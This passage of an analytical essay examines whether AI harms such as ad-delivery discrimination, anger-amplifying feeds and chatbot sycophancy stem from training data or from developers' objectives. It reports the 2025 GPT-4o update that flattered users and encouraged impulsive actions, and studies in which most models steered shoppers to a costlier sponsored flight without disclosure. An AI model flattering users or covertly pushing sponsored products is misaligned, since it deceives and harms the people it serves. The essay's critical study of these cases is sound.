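In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) could identify causes more clearly because they changed one thing at a time. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. To isolate the effect of budget, they showed the same ad to the same target audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people reached at very low budgets and less than 45% at high budgets. Raising the budget was enough to change the audience from mostly men to mostly women, as one would expect if women cost more to reach.

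They then advertised eleven kinds of job at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black. Price can't explain these differences, because all the ads faced the same competing advertisers. Audiences for housing ads ranged from 51% to over 72% Black. Facebook doesn't report race, so the researchers uploaded lists of white voters from some areas of North Carolina and Black voters from others, then inferred race from where Facebook showed the ads.

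The skew was there from the start, so people's reactions to the ads can't fully account for it. The researchers also took pictures that stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that users saw a white square but software could still read the image. When the ads targeted everyone in the United States, the audience was about 60% men for the invisible "male" pictures and about 45% men for the "female" ones.

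Facebook was therefore predicting who would be interested before anyone had seen the ad. It presumably learned to do this from reactions to earlier ads, which supports the data-centred view of this part of the problem. But the auction can exaggerate differences in the data. Only one ad wins, so a slight difference in predicted interest may become a large difference in who sees the ad, much as PULSE turned most cats into dogs when dogs were the majority.

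### The housing settlement

American law forbids discrimination in housing advertisements. In June 2022 Meta settled a lawsuit in which the Justice Department accused it of breaking that law, partly through the algorithms that choose who sees an ad. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a penalty of $115,054, the highest the law allows (Reuters, 2022). It also agreed to build a corrective tool, the Variance Reduction System.

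The system first works out each group's share of all the ad views that eligible users received in the past 30 days. It compares this with the group's share of views of the housing ad:

variance = ½ Σ |eligible share − actual share|.

If men and women should each get half the views but men get 40% and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Meta then raises or lowers its bids for later viewers to close the gap. The bidding software doesn't receive any individual's sex or race, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if it closes the gap, the effect is the same as if it had. The Justice Department required Meta to keep the variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing ads by sex and 81.0% by estimated race.

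Guidehouse, the firm that Meta pays to check its compliance, confirmed that Meta met the targets from May to August 2024, but it works from figures that Meta supplies. Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the correction on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it.

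On average, the correction that brought this improvement also reduced an ad's reach by 9.8% and raised the advertiser's cost per person reached by 12%. In four of six tests with a hair-product ad that normally went mostly to Black women, both of the groups compared saw less of the ad. Splitting the budget between groups reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's method.

The settlement also wrongly measures variance by views instead of people, so an ad that a hundred men see once each and one woman sees a hundred times has a variance of zero. Meta may also leave a fixed share of ads uncorrected, and it can choose the largest ones. Judging by the sizes of political ads on its platforms, exempting the largest 19% could exempt 79% of all views.

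Meta chose to extend the system to ads for jobs and credit, where it has no legal targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, 55% to 60% of its audience was Black, close to the 60% to 65% without correction. With the housing label, 43% to 44% of the audience was Black. The settlement set no rules for education ads either, and *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) raised the concern that similar discrimination could occur there.

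In May 2026, *Into the Unknown* described the correction as still operating for housing, credit and job ads. The court's supervision was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended it, any correction for housing ads since then has been voluntary, as it already was for credit and job ads.

Meta's correction changes its bids but not its click predictions, so its success with housing ads supports the narrow goal-centred claim that a different target can reduce harm without new training data. That success counts somewhat against the wide claim, because Meta kept selling ads for profit. Supporters of the wide claim can respond that Meta chose a version that burdens advertisers and users, and that the version it had no legal duty to make effective hardly worked.

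### Ranking by engagement

Social media companies earn more from advertising when people spend longer on their platforms, so they rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent reading. Suppose a platform counts a reply as worth ten likes. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, so its score is 0.10 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.15. A post insulting a political party has a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, mostly from angry people, so its score is 0.02 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.32. The platform ranks the insult above the photo even if its predictions are accurate.

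*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested what such a ranking does on Twitter. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each user, and also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

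The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger followed a bell curve, the algorithm's average tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers with a lower opinion of that side. Readers on the left and right both felt this last effect, so it is closer to a harm to everyone than to unequal treatment of groups.

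The researchers also asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the newest tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed keeps people on the platform longer, so people evidently spend time on some tweets they say they would rather not see.

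Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each person from the same tweets, ranking first the ones the person had said they wanted. This list contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common. Ranking by what people say they want instead of by engagement would therefore make the feed calmer and possibly more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the list contained much less hostility to opponents and was no more one-sided than the others.

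This list came from only about twenty tweets per person, and a real platform could choose from thousands. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It is also unclear whether the effect on readers lasts. Milli and colleagues discuss a 2023 experiment in which Guess and colleagues changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on how those people felt about political opponents. That experiment couldn't show whether ranking encourages people to write angrier posts, which would make the chronological feed angrier too.

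### Flattery from user approval

A chatbot can learn to please people in much the same way. After pre-training, OpenAI trains its models further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI chooses the signals and how much each one counts.

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.95. If training gives approval a weight of w and accuracy a weight of 1 − w, the frank answer's total score is 0.9 − 0.4w and the flattering one's is 0.6 + 0.35w. When w is above 0.4, the flattering answer's total is higher and the chatbot learns to flatter, even though the records of what users approved of are correct.

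On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and didn't report a test that removed only the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from rewarding user approval.

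Before OpenAI launched the update, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it because of those users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI had used users' approval both to reward the model in training and to judge whether the training had worked, so the user trial was likely to repeat the training's error.

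### Sponsored answers

Chatbots are expensive to run, and advertising is an obvious way to pay for them. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) notes that Google earned more than $260 billion from ads in 2024 and proposes ways to fit ads into a chatbot's answers. It also quotes US consumer-protection policy, which treats an ad as deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is impartial.

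Wu and colleagues tested 23 leading models as shopping assistants. The operator's instructions nudged each model towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of the models recommended it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiment with twelve models and got a similar result. It also tested four requests that a user could add. The most effective, asking for a table, reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models. But people have to know that they need this protection, and they may well not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which people often failed to notice personalised ads in a chatbot's answers and sometimes preferred answers with undisclosed ads.

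The flight experiments show what models will do if an operator asks, but they don't measure how often operators ask. They are good evidence that commercial bias can arise without skewed training data, because the steering came from the operator's instructions. *LLMAdBench* also describes PILA, a program that inserts sponsored content into an answer after the model has written it, so cleaning the model's training data would have no effect on those ads.

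### Does profit explain the harm?

A company's profit from a harmful system does not by itself show that the pursuit of profit caused the harm, though critics of such companies often reason this way. The conclusion also requires that the company set the system to pursue whatever brings in money, and that changing this goal would reduce the harm if everything else stayed the same.

The housing ads come closest to meeting the second condition, since Meta changed its bidding and the racial gap shrank. On Twitter, the ranking rule explains the extra anger, but Milli and colleagues didn't measure revenue, and a calmer feed might have earned as much. OpenAI changed several things at once. The same way of making money can also have different results. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) compared ads for similar jobs at companies with different proportions of male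 and female employees. On Facebook, the ads reached men and women unequally in a way that qualifications couldn't justify, but the researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, which also sells ads. A public agency can also choose a harmful target without earning anything from it.

Defenders of the companies can argue that a system that learns from users gives them what they choose, since people reply to insults and approve of flattery. This is partly true, because Milli and colleagues' participants still preferred attacks on their opponents to attacks on their own side when asked directly. But it can't explain why women saw the careers ad less often even though they clicked on it more. Clicks and minutes also don't capture everything people want, since Milli and colleagues found that users' stated wishes differ from their behavior. Companies decide whether to rank by clicks or by stated wishes,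 although they have a practical reason to use clicks, since few users ever answer a survey.

Another defence comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued that competition puts employers who discriminate at a disadvantage. If prejudice keeps one group's wages at $18 an hour while equally good workers earn $20, an employer without the prejudice can hire the first group, save $2 an hour and undercut its rivals. Lambrecht and Tucker reply that this works only if the disadvantaged group is cheaper. Women are more expensive to reach with ads, so an employer who insists on reaching both sexes equally pays more than its competitors. If their explanation of the careers ad is right, competition between advertisers caused the gap. Advertisers can avoid such a gap with a bigger budget, as Ali and colleagues found, but only if they know about it. Competition could also protect chatbot users from hidden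 ads if they switched to a more honest rival, but they would first have to notice the ads.

Companies also sometimes give up engagement. OpenAI withdrew a model that its test users had liked. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and change Facebook and Instagram to settle claims that the platforms had harmed and addicted children, according to *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026). The changes include a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers and the option of a chronological feed, according to *Statement on Meta's Landmark Settlement with the US Government* by the former Meta director Stonelake (2026). She adds that Meta had always disputed that its designs contributed to harming children, and that it settled during a federal trial.

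That settlement is weak evidence that companies restrain themselves, since Meta acted under legal pressure. OpenAI's decision to drop the flattery is better evidence. A critic may answer that flattery would eventually have driven users away, so dropping it was also good business. That may be true, but if keeping and dropping the flattery both count as pursuing profit, nothing OpenAI did could have counted against the critic's explanation. To make the explanation testable, the critic would have to say in advance how soon the company should start to care about lost users, and what the company would do differently if it cared about something other than money.

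## The case for talking about power and ideology instead of bias

The profit motive can't fully explain a harmful target, since a company that wants to make money still has to choose among many profitable products. Some critics therefore look for a deeper explanation in the unequal society where people choose these goals and in the beliefs that make the choices seem normal. They would rather talk about power and ideology than about bias, although both words are at least as hard to define.

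### Injustice without a culprit

Kwame Ture and Charles Hamilton explained institutional racism in *Black Power* (1967) by comparing two causes of death in Birmingham, Alabama. White terrorists who bomb a church and kill Black children commit individual racism. But hundreds of Black babies also died in the city every year for lack of food, shelter and medical care, which Ture and Hamilton blamed on established institutions. People who would never plant a bomb could keep supporting these institutions with a clear conscience. Ture and Hamilton still believed that anti-Black attitudes kept the institutions running.

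The philosopher Iris Marion Young described a kind of wrong that doesn't require such attitudes. Structural injustice, as she defined it, exists when ordinary social processes expose large groups to domination, or deprive them of the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving other people wide opportunities. *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (Lin and Chen, 2022) retells Young's story of Sandy, a mother who becomes homeless because rents are high, landlords want a deposit, and she needs a home that suits her children and lets her get to work. No landlord mistreats her and no law keeps her out. Landlords, employers and transport planners may each act acceptably, but their combined decisions put people in her position at risk of losing their homes.

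Maeve McKeown, another philosopher, classifies such cases by what powerful people could do about them. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, summarise her three kinds:

- A pure structural injustice results from many people acting acceptably, without meaning harm or trying to exploit anyone.
- An avoidable one continues because powerful people or institutions could change it but don't. McKeown puts homelessness here, since rich states could end it.
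- A deliberate one continues because powerful agents keep it going for their own gain. Her example is multinational companies that threaten to leave a country unless its government keeps garment workers' wages low.

A case can move from one kind of injustice to another. The shift of American tax audits towards poorer people was apparently unplanned, but once the IRS had confirmed the racial gap in audits, the part it could correct was avoidable. The selection program may have been the same before and after that confirmation, so nobody could tell which kind of injustice it was from the software alone.

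Lin and Chen also follow Young in arguing that everyone who takes part in an unjust structure shares a duty to help change it, so the duty doesn't fall on software engineers alone. Branford and Kraft assign more of it to those with more power. This makes the idea easier to apply, because when everyone shares a duty equally, each person can easily leave it to the others.

### How an ideology can be part of an objective

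In the neutral sense, an ideology is any set of beliefs and values that guides action. Environmentalism and faith in free markets are both examples. Everyone who sets a target, including the critics, has an ideology in this sense.

In the critical sense, an ideology helps to keep an unjust arrangement in place. The philosopher Tommie Shelby holds that it must do this by misrepresenting society. The belief that poor people are poor because they are lazy would qualify if it is false and leads voters to refuse them help. Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at MIT, uses the term more broadly, to include the shared meanings and practices through which people organise their lives as well as their beliefs. In her view, even a true belief can play a part. If pupils at a school mock girls who are good at maths, "girls here don't like maths" may become true, and repeating it will discourage more girls.

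This difference matters for systems that learn from accurate records. A model that correctly predicts which pupils will drop maths could carry an ideology in Haslanger's sense. For it to carry one in Shelby's sense, somebody would also have to misread the prediction, perhaps as proof that girls lack talent for maths.

An ideology is part of a system's objective if the people who set the objective relied on that ideology when deciding what the system should do. Facebook's "real name" policy is an example. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, recall that in 2015 Facebook's software failed to recognise the names of hundreds of Indigenous people in North America as real and cancelled their accounts. It flagged names that had several words or unusual capital letters. Miceli and colleagues accept that this can be described as a problem of unbalanced data, with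 too many English names and too few from other cultures, but they call that description insufficient because it doesn't address what a real name is, who gets to decide, or whether Facebook needs such a rule.

Adding many Indigenous names to the training data would probably have saved most of those accounts, but it would not have helped a woman who uses an invented name to hide from a violent former husband. Even a perfect name checker would flag her account, because the rule itself forbids invented names.

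Two beliefs are involved here, and the case for calling them ideology is stronger for the first. The assumption that real names look like "John Smith" misrepresents the way many people name their children, and it caused members of a disadvantaged group to lose their accounts, so it plausibly meets Shelby's definition. The belief that people should be identifiable online is a value that Facebook could defend as a protection against fraud and harassment. It is an ideology in the neutral sense, but a critic would need a further argument to show that it helps sustain an injustice.

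A critic also can't tell from the target alone why somebody chose it. A company with no opinion about names might still require real ones because advertisers pay more to reach people they can identify. To show that a company's belief led to the rule, a critic would need something like records of its discussions, or a rival that faced the same commercial pressure but held a different belief and wrote a different rule.

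### Unequal lives before the data

The critics' full argument, which combines claims from several writers, is that AI harms people mainly because they already have a weak position in society. Those who call this harm bias look for a fault in a dataset, a program or a person. Correcting the fault doesn't change the position of the people harmed, and it may help a harmful system spread. Meanwhile, people neglect to ask whether anyone should build the system.

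Zajko makes the claim about social position most fully. Sociologists have shown how families pass on advantages and disadvantages through money, schooling and expectations, so the inequality is already entrenched before anyone uses an AI system. He complains that writers on AI bias say little about class. They usually treat race and gender as protected categories, but many people think it normal to treat the poor differently.

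In health research, social position can matter before anyone collects training data. Lin and Chen cite figures on two genetic diseases of similar severity in the United States. Cystic fibrosis, which affects mostly white people, gets 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which affects mostly Black people. Developers need money and digital records, so they are more likely to build a diagnostic tool for cystic fibrosis. The tool might work perfectly for every patient who uses it and still widen the gap in care between Black and white Americans. An auditor who examined its data would find nothing wrong, because the gap would come from the lack of a similar tool for sickle cell anaemia.

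But harm doesn't always follow social position. The ChatGPT update that flattered people could mislead a rich investor as easily as a poor one. The newer language models that favour job applicants with Black-sounding names are a stronger counterexample, because the theory predicts the opposite. The claim is more plausible as a tendency that is strongest where a system copies how institutions already treat people.

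### Looking for the fault inside the system

Miceli and colleagues argue that research on bias "locates the problem within technical systems" and hides its causes. Their main evidence concerns data workers, whom companies pay to label pictures and text for training. Some researchers treat these workers' opinions as a source of error. For example, Hube and colleagues found in 2019 that strong personal views can distort labels, and they proposed ways to reduce the effect.

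Miceli and colleagues interviewed data workers in Argentina and Venezuela. One of them, a retired Venezuelan woman they call Melba, had a monthly pension worth one US dollar, which would not buy half a dozen eggs. Workers around Buenos Aires earned the equivalent of $1.80 an hour. The workers labelled data as managers and clients instructed, and those on online platforms risked a ban if they disobeyed. These workers have little room to impose their opinions, so a skew in the labels may come from the client.

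An experiment could show how often that happens, which interviews can't. Left-wing and right-wing workers could label the same thousand posts as abusive or acceptable under two sets of instructions. If one group marked 200 posts as abusive and the other 210 under the first set, and 400 and 410 under the second, the instructions would explain nearly all the variation. If one group marked 200 and the other 400 under both sets, Hube and colleagues would be right to worry about the workers.

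The obvious objection to this part of the argument is that broad definitions of bias already include society, as Friedman and Nissenbaum's did in 1996. But Nissenbaum is also one of the critics. With Julia Powles, she later called the effort to solve AI bias "a seductive diversion", a phrase that Miceli and colleagues quote.

Lin and Chen keep the word "bias" but redefine it. They say that AI bias exists when AI systems interact with other social factors to worsen existing inequalities, giving some people undeserved burdens and others unearned benefits. Their definition answers the complaint that "bias" leaves out institutions, but it excludes some cases that most people would call bias. A hiring model that favours Black applicants over equally qualified white ones might not count, because it doesn't deepen an existing inequality.

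Zajko replies to the broad definitions that "societal bias" often means little more than any social pattern that somebody doesn't want. People can use the term without saying what they want instead, whereas words such as "inequality" and "oppression" at least lead to that question. He also points out, correctly, that reducing bias is not the same as reducing oppression. But "oppression" doesn't specify a better society either, and people who use the word disagree about what one would look like.

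The case for changing terms depends more on how researchers behave than on how dictionaries define "bias". *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) examines how AI ethics papers used ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. Many mentioned it only briefly, or used its data to make predictions of reoffending fairer. They often didn't examine where the data came from, or what "reoffending" measures in a country where police suspect some groups more than others. This supports Miceli and colleagues' claim about where researchers direct their attention, but Birhane and colleagues didn't count how many papers neglected these questions, and they discuss two that did examine them.

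### Repairs that leave the cause alone

Zajko distinguishes conservative from radical approaches to AI. By conservative he means preserving existing social arrangements, regardless of an engineer's party politics. He accepts that some arrangements deserve preserving, but objects that most fairness researchers never consider the radical alternative. They might improve a program that police use, for instance, without asking how far public safety should depend on the police.

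His discussion of equal opportunity explains how correcting a biased system can leave most of an inequality in place. In a hypothetical example, 100 rich and 100 poor school leavers apply to a university. Because the rich applicants had better schools and more help at home, 60 of them reach the required standard, compared with 20 of the poor applicants. The university's software wrongly rejects five of those 20, so 60 rich and 15 poor applicants get in. If the university corrects the software, all 20 qualified poor applicants get in. Equally qualified people then have equal chances, but the gap is still 40 places, and closing it would require changing the schools or the admission standard.

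It would still be wrong to dismiss the repair, because in the same example five people go to university who otherwise wouldn't have, and they don't have to wait for better schools. The new target for the American hospital software also helped without any change in the country's health system. Miceli and colleagues concede that such corrections sometimes reduce harm. Their argument also depends on the claim that small repairs make larger reforms less likely. That may happen if a repair relieves the pressure for change, but a successful repair may also show that change is possible. Neither they nor Zajko offers evidence on which effect is more common.

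Philosophers have a similar dispute about changing people's minds. Haslanger argues that individual prejudice alone can't explain persistent injustice. In an example she takes from the philosopher Ann Cudd, a couple called Larry and Lisa are equally talented, and neither thinks that raising children is women's work. When they have a baby, they can't afford child care, so one of them has to give up paid work. Lisa earns less, as women do on average, so she stops. Her decision makes her financially dependent on Larry and gives employers another reason to expect women to leave. The couple had no prejudice to correct, so changing their attitudes couldn't have prevented this.

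Alex Madva rejects a conclusion that people often draw from such examples, that policymakers should put structural reforms ahead of individual ones when they fight injustices such as racism. He calls this view "structural prioritism", according to the Brains Blog's *Symposium on Alex Madva's "A Plea for Anti-Anti-Individualism"*. In his 2016 paper, Madva argues that the view rests on too simple a psychology. People have to want a structural reform before it can happen, and they also have to carry it out. If a law requires equal pay, for example, a manager who thinks mothers are unreliable can obey it but stop promoting them.

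Haslanger, one of the symposium's commentators, had already accepted in 2015 that unconscious prejudice matters. She holds that social structures also shape what people think, so attitudes often can't change until circumstances do, and changes in attitude don't last without structural change. Both sides therefore think that minds and institutions affect each other, and they disagree mainly about where reformers should put most of their effort.

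The tax audits give some support to both sides. The IRS promised reforms under a head who took the racial gap seriously, which fits Madva's view that individuals matter. But the reforms lost their political backing when the government changed, and Haslanger warns about this kind of fragility.

The analogy with software is imperfect, however. Correcting one manager's prejudice affects the people that manager deals with. A hiring model that thousands of employers share is closer to an institution, and correcting it changes the conditions many applicants face. Critics who describe every technical correction as the opposite of structural reform overlook this.

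### When a repair helps a system spread

Miceli and colleagues also warn that removing bias can make a harmful system worse. Their main example is an oppressive government using accurate face recognition. To balance a set of photographs, someone has to find the missing faces, often among people the authorities already watch closely, and the authorities may then use the resulting system to watch them more effectively.

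A second danger is that a fairer system is used more widely. Suppose a benefits office runs 1,000 claims from a minority group through fraud software that wrongly flags 8% of them, twice the rate for everyone else. Engineers bring the rate down to 4%, and the gap disappears. The government is reassured and extends the software to 5,000 of the group's claims. The number of wrong accusations rises from 80 to 200, although the software has become fairer and more accurate.

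Whether this makes things worse depends on what happened to the other 4,000 claims before. If nobody checked them, 120 more people now face a false accusation. If clerks checked them and wrongly flagged 6%, they made 240 mistakes on top of the software's 80, and the total number of mistakes has fallen from 320 to 200. So critics who predict that repairing a system will do harm by spreading its use need to show that the repair caused the spread, and that the system is worse than whatever it replaced.

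### Does work on bias crowd out other questions?

Powles and Nissenbaum argue that the most serious effect of the focus on bias is that it pushes aside the question "should we be building these systems at all?" Miceli and colleagues explain why this diversion might last. Engineers hear that they can remove bias, but also that society is biased and its data always will be, so they stay busy with a problem they can never finish solving. In an essay that *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* summarises, the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri asks people to judge AI instead by how it shifts power and whether it improves life for those who have least.

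*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, drawn from 2008–09 and 2018–19. It covered more than 3,500 sentences and recorded each quality that a paper presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, the ability to generalise in 89% and efficiency in 84%. None mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Only 15% explained how their work connected to a need in society, and 98% did not mention possible harm. The share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% to 55% between the two periods.

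The finding about harm is hard to dispute, since only two papers mentioned it, but the finer classification is less certain. Pairs of readers agreed about values 87% of the time, though readers who seldom mark a value as present will often agree by chance. They scored 0.45 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The sample also consists of famous papers that had to fit a strict page limit, and it ends before NeurIPS, one of the conferences, asked authors in 2020 to discuss their work's wider effects.

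Birhane and colleagues go further and argue that researchers define these values in ways that help the powerful, which is harder to establish. Efficiency, for instance, can mean that a large company trains a bigger model for the same money, or that a small university can afford to train one at all. And a paper about a faster way to train models may not mention society because, as in number theory, the subject seldom comes up. The study shows what wins recognition in the field, but not whether an ideology is responsible.

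Ordinary machine-learning papers provide little evidence about the diversion claim, because most of them weren't about bias. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* provides more relevant evidence. It classified 526 papers from two AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, between 2018 and 2021.

| Share of AI ethics papers | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss a real application or a specific group of people | 41% | 59% |
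| Don't mention unequal effects on different groups | 61% | 29% |
| Make unequal effects a substantial or main subject | 12% | 37% |

One might have expected these figures to move the other way if work on bias had been driving out concern for the people AI harms. Birhane and colleagues welcome the change in the papers but still judge most of them shallow. Over the four years, 71% of the papers either left out unequal effects or mentioned them only in passing.

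The raters' judgments partly reflect their own position. They rated a few papers "inadequate", including one that described software the Los Angeles city attorney's office could use to prepare social services for people likely to be arrested again. The raters objected that the paper treated bias shallowly and said too little about racism in criminal justice. A reader who cared more about getting help to those people might have rated it higher. The raters agreed closely with one another, as people who share a point of view usually do.

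The survey doesn't settle the question Powles and Nissenbaum raise, because researchers can discuss unequal effects at length without asking whether anyone should build the system. A direct test would compare cities that considered buying the same policing software, to see whether those that ordered a bias audit were less likely to debate whether to buy it at all. They might be more likely to, since an audit that uncovers a serious fault can give opponents a strong argument. Until somebody does this kind of study, the claim about lost attention is a reasonable suspicion.

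### What a benchmark rewards

Companies show what they value partly through the tests they advertise. A benchmark is a standard set of scored tasks used to compare models. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that eleven developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Mathematics accounted for 41.7% of the highlights among the 15 most popular benchmarks. People working in industry made up 44% of the benchmarks' authors, and 49% for benchmarks published in 2025. Some popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning consisted mostly of science and maths questions, and their creators often presented the scores as progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities.

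This is evidence about how companies advertise their models. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, where developers report on safety, so a company could test its models carefully for bias without that testing showing up in their data. Maths questions are also popular because a computer can check the answers.

Branford and Kraft argue that the way the field uses benchmarks is an avoidable structural injustice. Most researchers mean well, and no single organisation created the race for high scores, but large companies profit from it and have the power to change it. They cite an earlier analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had a disproportionate number of questions about men and Western places. Most of the popular benchmarks for language models test only English. Researchers who work on other languages win less recognition, and those without expensive computers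 can't compete.

This argument shows how "ideology" can explain any result. Branford and Kraft call it marginalisation when developers ignore a minority language, but if developers include the language, they worry that the aim is to improve scores or reach more customers. Either result confirms the theory. To their credit, they also say that letting a community set its own standard for what makes a model good would count as real inclusion. An observer could check whether the language's speakers wrote the test and whether developers changed the model when it failed.

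The more useful part of the argument is its account of how a goal can produce skewed data. Companies have to pay for training data, and they have little reason to buy data that won't improve their scores. Suppose a benchmark has 90 questions about Western countries and 10 about the rest of the world. For the same price, a company can buy data that raises its accuracy by 10 percentage points on the Western questions, or by 50 points on the others, where its model is much weaker. The Western data adds nine correct answers and the other data adds five, so the company buys the Western data, even though it already has more of it.

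An auditor who later examined the model would find too little training data about most of the world and might reasonably blame its mistakes on that. But if the benchmark had 50 questions of each kind, the Western data would add five correct answers and the other data 25, so the same company would have bought the missing data. Branford and Kraft haven't measured how strongly benchmarks influence such purchases. Researchers could do so by changing the mix of questions in a popular benchmark and recording what developers collect next.

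## Where the political leanings of language models come from

Many researchers have found that chatbots' answers to questions about welfare or migration usually lean a little to the left. The data-centred school attributes this to the web, which may contain more left-wing than right-wing text, and the goal-centred school to the companies that build the models, which may prefer left-wing answers. Language models are well suited to testing these explanations because developers train them in stages, and some publish a copy of the model from each stage.

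### From web text to a chatbot

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word of a text. If "the government should" is followed by "spend" in 60 texts and by "save" in 40, a model that fits those texts well gives "spend" a probability of 60%. It has learned only what people tend to write. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text but often ignores instructions.

Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model again learns to predict the next word, this time in examples of good answers to requests. Many then show it pairs of answers with one marked as better, and a method called direct preference optimisation makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. If the people or programs comparing the answers always mark as better the one that sets out both sides of an argument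 about spending, the model will learn to set out both sides, even if web pages rarely do.

### Counting left-wing and right-wing texts

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) directly examined the training data of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three models whose makers publish their data and whose datasets don't overlap. They took between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset and had two other language models label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

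| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pre-training of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of OLMo 3's pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pre-training of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Fine-tuning examples | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
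| Preference pairs | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

Well over nine documents in ten were neutral, so small labelling errors could change the ratios considerably. If the labelling models had wrongly called 2% of Dolma 3's neutral documents left-leaning and none right-leaning, the true left-leaning share would be about 1.9%, below the right-leaning one. But the errors that Ceron and colleagues could measure would understate the left-leaning share relative to the right-leaning one. On news articles that people had already labelled, the models correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and labelled most of the rest neutral. The researchers also counted news articles by the known leaning of the outlet, which required no labelling, and again found more from left-leaning outlets in three of the four pre-training datasets. The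 direction of the skew is therefore fairly certain, but its exact size is not.

They then compared the data with what the models say. They gave each model 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. Each statement came in six wordings with twelve different instructions, and the researchers collected 30 answers to every combination, or 2,160 per statement. They averaged the answers into a stance on each of eight policy issues, from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favour). For the training data they used

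stance = (S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. With 80 documents in favour and 20 against, the stance is 0.6.

The political stances of the data and the models had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. OLMo 3's base model already had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 with its pre-training data, and fine-tuning raised the figure only to 0.96. Ceron and colleagues conclude that models already match their data after pre-training.

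The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It averages seven correlations, each based on only eight points, and five of them come from versions of OLMo 3. Pythia's correlation, 0.66, could be due to chance. The choice of issues also raises the correlations. Some are policies the left tends to support, such as a larger welfare state, and others are policies it tends to oppose, such as restrictive migration rules. If the data scores 0.5 on the first kind and −0.5 on the second, and a model scores 0.2 and −0.2, the correlation is a perfect 1. A left-wing party's manifesto that the model never trained on would probably correlate with it nearly as well. The four pre-training datasets also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon 2 would probably match OLMo 3's data about as well as its own.

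Ceron and colleagues say that they found an association, not a cause. Showing a cause would require training the same model on data with a different political mix and asking it the same questions.

### Before and after post-training

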